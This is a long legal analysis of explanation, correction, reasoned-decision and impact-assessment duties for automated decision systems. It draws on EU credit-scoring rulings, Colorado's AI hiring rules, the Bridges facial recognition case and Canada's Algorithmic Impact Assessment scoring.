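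In December 2023 the Court held that the score itself is an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in the law, because only the lender would owe an explanation, and it would lack the information held by the credit agency. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three legal grounds for producing the score and must explain the score to the person it scores.

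The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. A court could well find that V's ranking was the decision if E interviewed only the top fifth, but probably not if a manager read every application and often departed from the ranking.

V's role in using personal data also differs from SCHUFA's, and this difference may matter more. The GDPR puts these duties on the *controller*, the party that determines why and how to use the data. SCHUFA was a controller because it kept its own database and sold scores from it. A vendor that scores applicants on E's instructions is more likely to be a *processor* acting for E, in which case E keeps the duties. V would be closer to SCHUFA's position if it built its own profiles of job seekers and sold them to many employers. M is further from that position than V, since M neither holds a file on the applicant nor decides to score her.

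### What an explanation has to convey

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month after CK failed an automated credit check. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, to explain it. The parties then spent years disputing what would count as an explanation.

In February 2025 the Court held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to reach her result, including which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a firm might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, V might tell a rejected applicant that she scored 61 against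 a cut-off of 68, and would have scored 70 without a fourteen-month gap in her employment.

A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's in that case. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that would normally have denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. A person in CK's position therefore gets more than the Houston teachers did, because a European court can examine the secret and decide how much of it the person needs to see, while the Texas judge could stop the district from using a secret score.

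Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system. It applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so Article 86 would still apply to E if a manager approved each rejection. The article does not give the person a right to a correction or a second decision.

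Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected and lets member states give workers stronger protection. Because Article 86 depends on the Act's high-risk category, it will probably have little practical effect before the rules for that category begin in December 2027.

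### Colorado's notices

In Colorado, the notice E gives before using V's tool must include instructions for learning more. A prominent link near the application form would be enough. The act gives applicants no right to opt out, so they can use the notice only to decide whether to apply.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, require more. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must describe which categories of information affect the output and how it uses that output, and must offer people either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. But the rules cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. They also waive the opt-out and the appeal for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate, so an employer's procedural duty can depend on an outcome.

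The Colorado act requires E to give a rejected applicant a plain-language description within thirty days, but the description does not have to include reasons. The attorney general's August draft would require E to state the principal reasons specifically, disclose any score or inference behind them, and identify the data that produced that score or inference.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, argues that this goes beyond the statute, which requires only a description at first and further details on later request. That is a fair reading of the words, but the legislature also told the attorney general to make sure people receive "meaningful and understandable information", and an applicant learns little from hearing that a tool ranked her low unless she also hears why.

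Under the same draft, a deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons breaks the law. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concludes that, in practice, employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot produce reasons for individual results. Crenshaw calls this an "explainability mandate". The consumer bureau took the same position on credit, and what happened in Houston was similar.

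A rejected applicant can also ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. E must provide these details only to the extent that V gives it the necessary information. V has a separate duty to supply what E needs, but if V fails to do so, the applicant can neither get the details from E nor sue V for them.

The act does not extend this excuse to the plain-language description, where the draft puts the principal reasons. E may therefore be excused if V fails to identify a data source, but E is in breach if V fails to explain a score.

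The October draft would narrow the excuse. Crenshaw (2026) reports that it requires deployers to name their data sources and presumes that they know the sources their vendors use. The Chamber wants deployers to give categories such as "public records" instead, and says that tracing every source may be impossible. Some employers may be unable to trace them all, but a woman rejected because of a false court record needs to know which court to write to. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), by a privacy group (EPIC), a consumer federation (CFA) and a children's advocacy group (Fairplay), makes the related point that people can't correct data they haven't seen.

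The right of correction covers facts and excludes opinions, predictions and scores. If V's tool misread two dates and reported an employment gap that never existed, the applicant could have the dates corrected. Under the August draft, E would then have to make the decision again. If the gap is real but she thinks it should not count against her, the right does not help her.

She could then ask for human review, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output. Under the August draft, E has the burden of showing that a review would be unreasonable, given factors such as cost, the harm to the applicant and E's size. Review is presumed reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

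Two examples in the draft show how much the type of review matters. In the first, a landlord refuses to renew a lease because of recorded violations, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them, and the reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence. In the second, a shop refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer can stop after finding that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold. If E's reviewers took the second approach, they could confirm that V's tool had correctly applied an unfair criterion.

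Crenshaw asks the attorney general to drop the requirement of an independent reviewer, to state that a job is not automatically a basic human need, and to let reviewers use automated tools. An employer with one hiring manager would struggle to provide an independent reviewer, though the draft requires one only "whenever feasible". A ban on all automated help looks too broad, since software that only finds a missing document would do no harm, but letting V's tool check its own ranking would defeat the purpose of the review.

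The two sides disagree most about timing. Before taking action, the attorney general must give a company sixty days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay object that someone else will have the job or the apartment by the end of the sixty days. The August draft would make deployers suspend an adverse outcome, where possible, during a review that can take 45 days. Employers dislike this because a company like E would have to hold a warehouse job open while another candidate waited.

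Lenders can add the information Colorado requires to their federal notice instead of sending two notices, but AFSA (2026), the trade association for consumer credit companies, says its members need considerably more time to prepare. Consumer groups doubt the rules are strict enough. At the October hearing, an EPIC lawyer testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Much will depend on enforcement. The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for it in the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one employee's time.

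### What one explanation can reveal

These duties work best against mistakes that the affected person can recognise. She knows when she worked, whether she paid her rent and whether a criminal record belongs to someone else with the same name. Having to give reasons also exposes arbitrary decisions, because a deployer that cannot explain a score must either admit that or invent a reason, which it may be unable to defend when she challenges it.

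An unequal result is much harder for her to see. In the earlier example, E's software rejected 304 of 400 applicants. Suppose E sends each rejected applicant an accurate explanation, and many of these mention employment gaps. A woman who receives one learns why she was turned down, but neither she nor the other 163 rejected women learn that women passed at 18% and men at 30%. Even if some of them compared letters, they would not know how many men had similar gaps or how many women had passed.

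The August draft would allow but not require E to tell applicants how common each score was, and those figures would not be broken down by sex. By contrast, a duty on the decision-maker to look for differences between groups, such as the one at issue in the English *Bridges* case on facial recognition, does not rely on any one person to notice them.

An individual explanation can still help an applicant bring a disparate impact claim, because a letter that cites her employment gap points to the practice behind the disparity. She would still need the selection rates, which she might get only through a lawsuit or a regulator. She would also have to suspect discrimination, and a neutral-sounding reason may keep her from suspecting it.

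### How often people use these rights

Most people who could challenge a decision don't. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. According to the health research organisation KFF, these insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Roughly 306,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least partly, while more than 2.8 million refusals went unappealed.

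People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the high success rate does not mean that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong. But the insurers were probably wrong about more than a few of the people who did not appeal. Rejected job applicants probably appeal even less often, since they have no doctor to act for them and can apply elsewhere.

People who use their correction rights also find real errors. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012 on a study in which 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 21% got a report changed after disputing an error. For about 5%, the correction raised their credit score enough to put them in a better risk category. Few people check their reports so thoroughly on their own.

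A notice can fail because nobody reads it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and it could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. Colorado's August draft would require deployers to send explanations by two methods where they can. Crenshaw objects to the cost for large employers, but a second message costs little compared with errors on Michigan's scale.

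There is little comparable evidence on hiring software, and Colorado may not produce much. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and cure periods, but the act does not require anyone to count how many applicants asked for a correction or review, or how many of them got a different decision. The August draft would require each deployer to record every human review and whether it changed the result, but not to publish those records.

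## The duty to inquire and give reasons before deciding

Before making a decision, public bodies must find out what they need to know, consider it, and settle on reasons they can defend. They owe this duty in addition to any explanation they give a rejected applicant afterward, which covers only her case. American courts developed one version of the duty while reviewing federal agencies. Britain has a version specifically about equality, and in 2020 an English court applied it to a police force that had never found out whether its facial recognition software was biased.

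### Judging an agency by its own reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court can set aside an agency's decision if the decision is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but not merely because the court would have decided differently. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should uphold even a decision that seems unwise if the agency explained it and connected it rationally to the statute's purpose. The result can therefore depend heavily on which reasons a court may consider.

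The U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned the managers of a utility company who needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, to approve their plan to reorganise it. While the SEC was considering successive plans, the managers bought some of the company's preferred shares. The SEC accepted that they had paid a fair price and hidden nothing, but it thought earlier court decisions about trustees barred such purchases. The managers would therefore get back only what they had paid, plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company. The Supreme Court found that the earlier decisions did not bar the purchases.

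The SEC's lawyers then offered a better reason, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the SEC knew enough about reorganisations to justify a strict rule. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it decided. Congress had given the judgment to the SEC, and judges could not make it for the agency. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that courts are more lenient with Congress and with lower courts, whose acts they will uphold for reasons nobody gave at the time.

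After the managers' victory, the SEC reconsidered, refused them again, and this time gave its own experience as the reason. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the second refusal in an opinion by Justice Murphy.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned how good an agency's reasons have to be. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rescinded a federal standard that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit nearly all their cars with detachable automatic belts, and the agency doubted that enough people would leave them attached. According to Pierce (2026), the Court found that the agency had not considered an alternative to rescission and had relied on a finding that was inconsistent with the evidence. The alternative was to require airbags.

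The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) summarises this test as requiring an agency to examine the relevant data, connect the facts to its choice and give a satisfactory explanation. The decision is unlawful if the agency relies on improper factors or ignores an important aspect of the problem. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices who dissented in part, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its rules.

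The U.S. Supreme Court told the agency to consider the matter further, or else to keep the standard or amend it in a way its analysis supported. It did not order anyone to install airbags. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation then required automatic protection in all new cars, after a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986. Unlike the managers in *Chenery*, who had also won a second decision, the insurers in *State Farm* were better off as a result.

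### Due regard for equality

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 imposes the *public sector equality duty* on public authorities in Great Britain. In everything it does, an authority must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity, and foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and people who do not.

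Parliament created the first general version of the duty in 2000, after an inquiry found institutional racism in the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager in London. Until then, an authority was usually liable only if someone could show that it had acted unlawfully. The new duty required authorities to look for problems in their own practices without waiting for a complaint.

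The act does not say how much regard is due, so judges have worked it out case by case. *Bracking* (2013), which concerned the closure of a fund for disabled people, brought their principles together. An authority must consider equality before and while it forms a policy, and keep considering it afterwards. It must do so "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". If it lacks relevant information, it must obtain it, often by consulting the people affected. It cannot delegate the duty. But once it properly understands how a decision may affect equality, the authority itself decides how much weight to give that effect against cost, public safety or anything else.

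Because of that last principle, the duty is a process duty. Both sides accepted this in the leading case on how it applies to AI, the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The judges said that process duties in general matter because good processes tend to produce better-informed decisions and because they make authorities accountable whatever the outcome. This duty also reassures people of every race and sex that officials considered their interests before acting.

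### The South Wales facial recognition trial

Edward Bridges said he passed within ten feet of a police van on a Cardiff shopping street on 21 December 2017. Cameras on the van were scanning faces. NEC's NeoFace Watch software converted each face into a set of measurements and compared it with photographs on a watchlist. If the similarity score exceeded a threshold, the software alerted an officer, who looked at both pictures and decided whether to act. If there was no match, the system deleted the face data immediately. South Wales Police used the software about fifty times while trialling it and may have scanned half a million faces.

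Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued with the support of the organisation Liberty. He argued in part that such software may misidentify women or people from ethnic minorities more often than white men, and that the force had never found out whether NeoFace did. The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before its trial of the software began, and had not written another.

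Ed Bridges at first lost his challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. In 2019 the Divisional Court found "an air of unreality" in his discrimination argument because he had no firm evidence that the software discriminated. The court took reassurance from the fact that an officer checked every alert, and from figures that Constable Dominic Edgell had compiled from a year of deployments.

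| | Alerts | Correct | False | False alerts as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias. Many of the false alerts for women came from two faces on the watchlist whose generic features resembled those of many other people. As for race, "white north European" people accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones.

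The Court of Appeal saw that these figures could not settle the question, because Edgell knew who had triggered an alert but not who had walked past the cameras. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 faces, and 205 of the 208 false alerts involved white people. If 1,500 of the faces belonged to people from other groups, their three false alerts would give a rate of 0.2%, much the same as for white people. If only 300 did, their rate would be 1%, about five times as high. The system deleted almost every face it scanned, which was a vital protection for privacy but made it impossible for the force to measure bias on the street.

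Both sides also relied on experts. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, said that facial recognition software can have a high error rate for a group that is poorly represented in its training data. South Wales Police did not appear to know what data NEC had used, so he thought the force would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased. Paul Roberts, who worked for the vendor, replied that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. NEC would not release the data's precise make-up, sources or scale because they were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that these assurances did not rule out bias. He did not claim that NeoFace was biased, since he could not examine the data either.

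The court did not choose between the experts, and it accepted that there was no evidence of bias in this software. But it held that the Divisional Court had "put the cart before the horse" by relying on that absence. The duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information it ought to consider, and the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The officer's check did not meet the duty either, because people also misidentify strangers and, in any case, the force could learn nothing about the software from checking individual alerts. The force could not excuse itself by calling the project a trial, because a trial is when an authority most needs to gather information.

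South Wales Police breached the equality duty by failing to seek data on whether its software was biased, even though no one showed that it was. In a disparate impact claim, by contrast, missing data usually help the defendant, because the applicant has to prove a disparity.

The remedy was modest. The court declared that the force had breached the equality duty, that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. It did not order compensation, and it left the force to decide what to do next.

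### What a buyer cannot leave to its vendor

A party with a *non-delegable duty* can pay someone else to do the work, but remains responsible if the work isn't done properly. For example, a police force can hire a laboratory to test its software, but the force must still make sure that the test happens, understand the results and take them into account. In *Bridges*, the judges said that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but that it did not relieve the police of their own duty.

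NEC was not a defendant, and the court did not require it to disclose anything. It was in much the same position as the software company in the Houston teachers' case, which could keep its formula secret but risked losing its customer. If a Cardiff council wanted to use V's ranking tool, it could not simply accept V's assurance that the tool was fair to women. It would have to ask for test results, arrange its own test or buy something else. V would then have a commercial reason to test the tool, even though section 149 imposes no duty on V.

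How well this works depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A large police force choosing among several vendors can insist on evidence, but a small council has less leverage over V, and V may have even less over M. If M refuses to say anything about its training data, the council must decide what it can establish without M's help.

A tester can measure bias in facial recognition software without seeing its training data, by running photographs of known people through the software and counting the errors for each group. The experts in *Bridges* argued about the training data, which may be necessary to explain a bias.

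*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written for Essex Police, shows how the duty affected procurement. When the force chose a live facial recognition system in 2024, it asked the supplier for any independent bias tests, expressly to satisfy the equality duty. The software's developer, Corsight, provided results from two American government bodies. Corsight said these showed some of the smallest differences between groups of any algorithm tested. Britain had no agreed standard for such tests, so the force had to judge for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

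### Bias testing after *Bridges*

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports tests of NEC's software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. At the recommended threshold and with a watchlist of 10,000, the live system would produce about one false alert for every 6,000 people passing. The forces' own summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, says the differences between groups are not statistically significant at some settings. At lower thresholds, however, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often than white or Asian people.

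So whether the system is biased depends partly on the threshold, which NEC can suggest but the police can change. Even an accurate assurance from the vendor would not have covered a force that later lowered the threshold to catch more suspects.

Independent testing came much later for the facial search in the Police National Database, which police use about 25,000 times a month to search 19 million custody photographs. The facial search dates from 2013 and was upgraded in 2021, a year after *Bridges*, but officials did not commission the tests until the winter of 2023, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Cognitec's algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. It also wrongly included people from some groups more often than others. At one setting, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) measured false positive rates of 0.04%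 for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had responded to the findings by raising the threshold, which reduced the bias, but had reversed the change a month later after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said it was "more by luck than design" that no evidence of harm to an individual had emerged. The data protection regulator complained that nobody had told it about the bias.

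The Home Office bought another algorithm, and testers found that it could run without significant differences between groups. Police chiefs updated their equality assessments and reissued training on checking matches by eye. In November 2026 the department said that forces could begin rolling out a new, independently tested algorithm for these searches in 2027.

False alerts looked reassuringly rare in Essex. Jennings counts 76 deployments, about 2.6 million faces, some 350 correct alerts and four false ones, so about 1% of alerts were false, compared with 72% in Edgell's figures. Most of that improvement probably comes from better software, though the need to show evidence of accuracy may have helped Essex choose it.

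But a Cambridge University study and a National Physical Laboratory test both found the software better at correctly recognising Black men than white men. A Black man on the watchlist was therefore more likely to be caught than a white man on the same list, even if the police never stopped anyone by mistake. In March 2026, Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force had suspended deployments. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, noted that the force was soon ready to resume them after a software update and policy changes.

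Big Brother Watch accused the force of accepting the vendor's claims without question and using a system it had not tested. The accusation is partly unfair, because the American results came from government testers rather than from Corsight. But those results dated from 2022, and the force commissioned its own tests only after deployments had begun. If *Bridges* requires an authority to satisfy itself before it acts, results selected by the vendor seem a weak basis for that judgment. No court has ruled on what Essex did.

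### Who can enforce the duty

The law firm Gowling WLG points out in *Facial recognition*, its note on *Bridges*, that the equality duty binds a private company only when the company is exercising a public function. The American duty to give reasons applies to government agencies. E, a private warehouse company, could therefore buy V's tool without asking about bias and breach neither duty. If the tool discriminated, E might be liable for the result, but a rejected applicant would first have to find out about the discrimination.

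Someone has to bring the case, even against a public body. An English claimant needs a sufficient interest in the decision and must normally start proceedings within three months. She cannot win damages for a breach of the equality duty alone, so she is likely to need a campaign group's backing. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also enforce the duty, but it has many other authorities to monitor. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, more than five years passed between *Bridges* and the courts' next discussion of AI in public decisions.

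That next case did not develop the equality duty. Police in London had stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after live facial recognition mistook him for his brother. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much discretion. Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim in April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, because the policy now set clear limits on where officers could use the cameras and whom they could look for. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) records that the claimants brought no challenge under section 149. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity, given concerns that police use the cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. Thompson has said he intends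 to appeal.

### Careful decisions that are still unfair

An authority can inquire thoroughly and still make a bad decision. Suppose the Cardiff council tests V's tool and finds that it passes women at 60% of the rate for men. The council consults women's groups, records the finding, considers two alternatives and concludes that the savings justify using the tool. It has probably shown due regard, but using the tool may still be unlawful as indirect discrimination. An applicant would have to bring a separate claim for that, and the council could try to justify the gap.

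Essex faced a milder version of this choice. The police chief scientific adviser told the force that lowering its threshold from 55 to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7% and the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%. He doubted this was worth it, but he also advised against raising it above 55 because the system would miss dangerous offenders. Section 149 requires Essex to understand such a trade-off, but does not specify how many missed offenders justify stopping one innocent person. Jennings, the officer who wrote the assessment, also authorises deployments.

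Going to court may not help if the authority would have reached the same decision anyway. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the breach. An American agency may have to decide again, but it can reach the same result for different reasons, as happened in *Chenery*.

Defenders of these duties reply that most of their effect comes before a case reaches a judge. An official who has to ask about bias may choose another product, and one who has to write down a reason may notice that the reason is poor. Events since *Bridges* partly support this. Essex asked for bias tests when it bought its software and suspended deployments when later tests found a problem. The Home Office bought and tested a replacement for a biased algorithm. Neither acted under a court order. In March 2024, two months before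 Thompson and Carlo sued, the Metropolitan Police decided to review its facial recognition policy, and it replaced the policy that September.

It is harder to say how much of this the duty caused. The Metropolitan Police began its review three weeks after officers wrongly stopped Thompson, and press coverage or fear of scandal can also make officials act. Nobody can count the decisions that authorities changed without publicity, or the questions they never asked. The national database is strong evidence against relying on the duty alone, because six years after the court in *Bridges* urged every police force to check for racial and gender bias, forces were still waiting for a replacement algorithm.

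The government now wants more specific rules. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans to make clear that police technology must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules, so enforcement would no longer depend on individuals like Bridges bringing claims. Private businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition to tackle crime would get a separate legal code. The announcement does not mention employers or lenders that use other kinds of AI.

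## Impact assessments and internal risk management

An impact assessment is a written record of the inquiry that an organization has a duty to make. A law that requires one has to specify what triggers it, who writes it, what it must cover, whom the writer must consult, who may read it and when it needs updating. It should also specify what must happen if the findings are bad, but many such laws barely address this.

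### The environmental model

Impact assessments follow a model from American environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, a federal agency must prepare an *environmental impact statement* before it builds, funds or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the project's likely effects, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives.

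The U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) arose from a plan for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service compared five levels of development in a study of almost 150 pages. It expected new houses around the resort to fill the valley with wood smoke and reduce the mule deer's winter range, but it approved a resort for 8,200 skiers at a time. An appeals court objected that the agency had no finished plan for preventing the damage, and said it had to work out the worst case if it could not predict the effect on the deer.

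The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both objections. It held that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones. Once the Forest Service had properly studied the consequences, it could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd. It had to discuss ways to reduce the harm but did not have to adopt any.

Many of those remedies were outside the agency's power. Only state and local governments could restrict wood stoves, rezone the deer's winter range or control loose dogs. The Court saw no reason to delay the permit until those governments decided what to do, and it regarded the impact statement as a way to warn them in time. V would often be in the Forest Service's position. It can write in its instructions that someone should read the rejected applications, but only E can assign an employee to do so. V's assessment could therefore list a remedy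 for every risk even if nobody carried any of them out.

The justices did think the procedure was "almost certain" to affect agencies' decisions, partly because publishing a draft lets outsiders criticise it. The public's chance to do so is now less secure, because in 2025 the White House council withdrew its government-wide rules on these statements and left each agency to set its own procedures.

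### How far downstream to look

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and produced an environmental impact statement of over 3,600 pages. The Board studied the railway's effects on wetlands and wildlife in detail, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling the line would encourage or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court cancelled the approval because both effects were reasonably foreseeable and so needed fuller analysis.

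All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how detailed and how broad a statement should be. An inadequate statement does not necessarily invalidate the project's approval, unless there is reason to think that the agency might have rejected the project after writing a better statement. A challenger may therefore have to show that the omission could have affected the decision, which is hard to do without the missing analysis.

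The majority held that the Board could leave drilling and refining out of its review because they were separate projects that other people would undertake and other agencies would regulate. The Board was not responsible for them just because it could foresee them. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) says the ruling narrows the reviews the law requires. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a Cato Institute article, supports the ruling and notes that the Supreme Court has never decided a NEPA case in a challenger's favour.

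M could make almost the same argument about its model. V's tool is a separate product, E's hiring is a separate activity, and M does not know where its model will end up, just as the Board did not know which refineries would take the oil. If the majority's reasoning applied to AI, M could assess only the model, and not what customers do with it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, reached the same result on a narrower ground that would help M less. She reasoned that an agency need not study harm it could not lawfully have prevented. The Board could not reject a railway because of what third parties would do with its cargo, since railways are *common carriers*, which must carry any goods on reasonable request. M is not a common carrier and can refuse a customer, forbid a use in its contracts or retrain its model, so on Sotomayor's reasoning it would have to consider at least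 some downstream harm.

The comparison has two further problems. First, the majority could point to other agencies with authority over wells and refineries, but a private employer in most American states has no duty to assess hiring software, so an effect that M leaves out may never be examined. Second, the Board was able to make a useful estimate of effects it was not required to study. Without knowing which refinery would receive which train, it estimated that burning the extra oil could produce between 0.04% and 0.1% of global greenhouse gas emissions. M could similarly test how its model treats job applications in general without knowing about E.

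### What the AI versions require

Colorado has dropped the impact assessment duty from its 2024 act, but Canada's federal government and the EU have kept theirs. The table compares their duties with Colorado's original one.

| | Who writes it, and when | Who sees it | What a bad finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental impact statement | A federal agency, before approving a project | The public and other agencies | A reasoned decision, which may be to go ahead |
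| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A federal department, at the design stage and again before launch | The public | More safeguards as the score rises |
| EU data protection impact assessment | The controller, before risky use of personal data | The regulator, if high risk remains | Consultation with the regulator, which can forbid the use |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers, before first use | A national regulator; the public sees a summary from public authorities | No set consequence |
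| EU provider's risk management | The provider, throughout the system's life | Regulators on request; deployers learn of known risks | Changes until the provider judges the remaining risk acceptable |

### Scoring a system in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when federal departments use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Departments must complete the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the consultation and safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score.

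Suppose a department wants software to screen benefit applications and scores 90 out of 169 for risk and 61 out of 77 for safeguards. The risk score is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III (51% to 75%). The safeguards score is 79.2% of the maximum, which is too low to earn a deduction from the risk score. One more point for safeguards would bring it to 80.5%. The risk score would then fall to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system would be at Level II.

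That one point moves the system from Level III, where a person must make the final decision on each application and the head of the department must approve the system, to Level II, where the software can decide alone and no senior official has to approve it. The department might earn the point by consulting one more group, without changing the software.

The instructions also tell officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes a system look less risky when officials know less about it. If the same department lost six risk points because it did not know some of the answers, it would score 84, or 49.7%, and reach Level II with no extra safeguards. In *Bridges*, by contrast, South Wales Police broke the law because it had not found out whether its software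 was biased.

Systems at Levels II to IV need review by outside experts, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department choose them. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. At Level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system, so people outside the department can stop it.

The directive requires departments to test for unintended bias before launch but sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. When a department licenses proprietary software from a vendor, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it, or have outsiders do so, for an audit, investigation or court case. Such a right would have helped the Houston school district, which could not examine the formula behind its teachers' scores.

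Systems with low impact scores carry few duties under the directive. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work record 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. This put the system at Level I, where the directive requires no outside review and no notice to claimants. The assessment is public, however, so outsiders who think the department underrated the risk have a record they can dispute. The assessment used an earlier version of the questionnaire. The World Privacy Forum (2024) found that officials had revised the scoring over time and still called the tool a work in progress.

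Software and the people it affects can also change after launch. Departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever they alter what a system does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extends the same check to significant modifications of systems bought since April 2020.

### Assessments by European deployers

Under the GDPR, a controller must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The regulation lists systematic automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects as one such use. The Rotterdam warehouse in the earlier example would almost certainly need an assessment before ranking applicants with V's tool. It would have to describe how and why it would use the data, consider whether the use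 was necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it would address them. It would also have to consult its data protection officer, if it had one, and seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". V would have to help if it processed the data on the warehouse's behalf.

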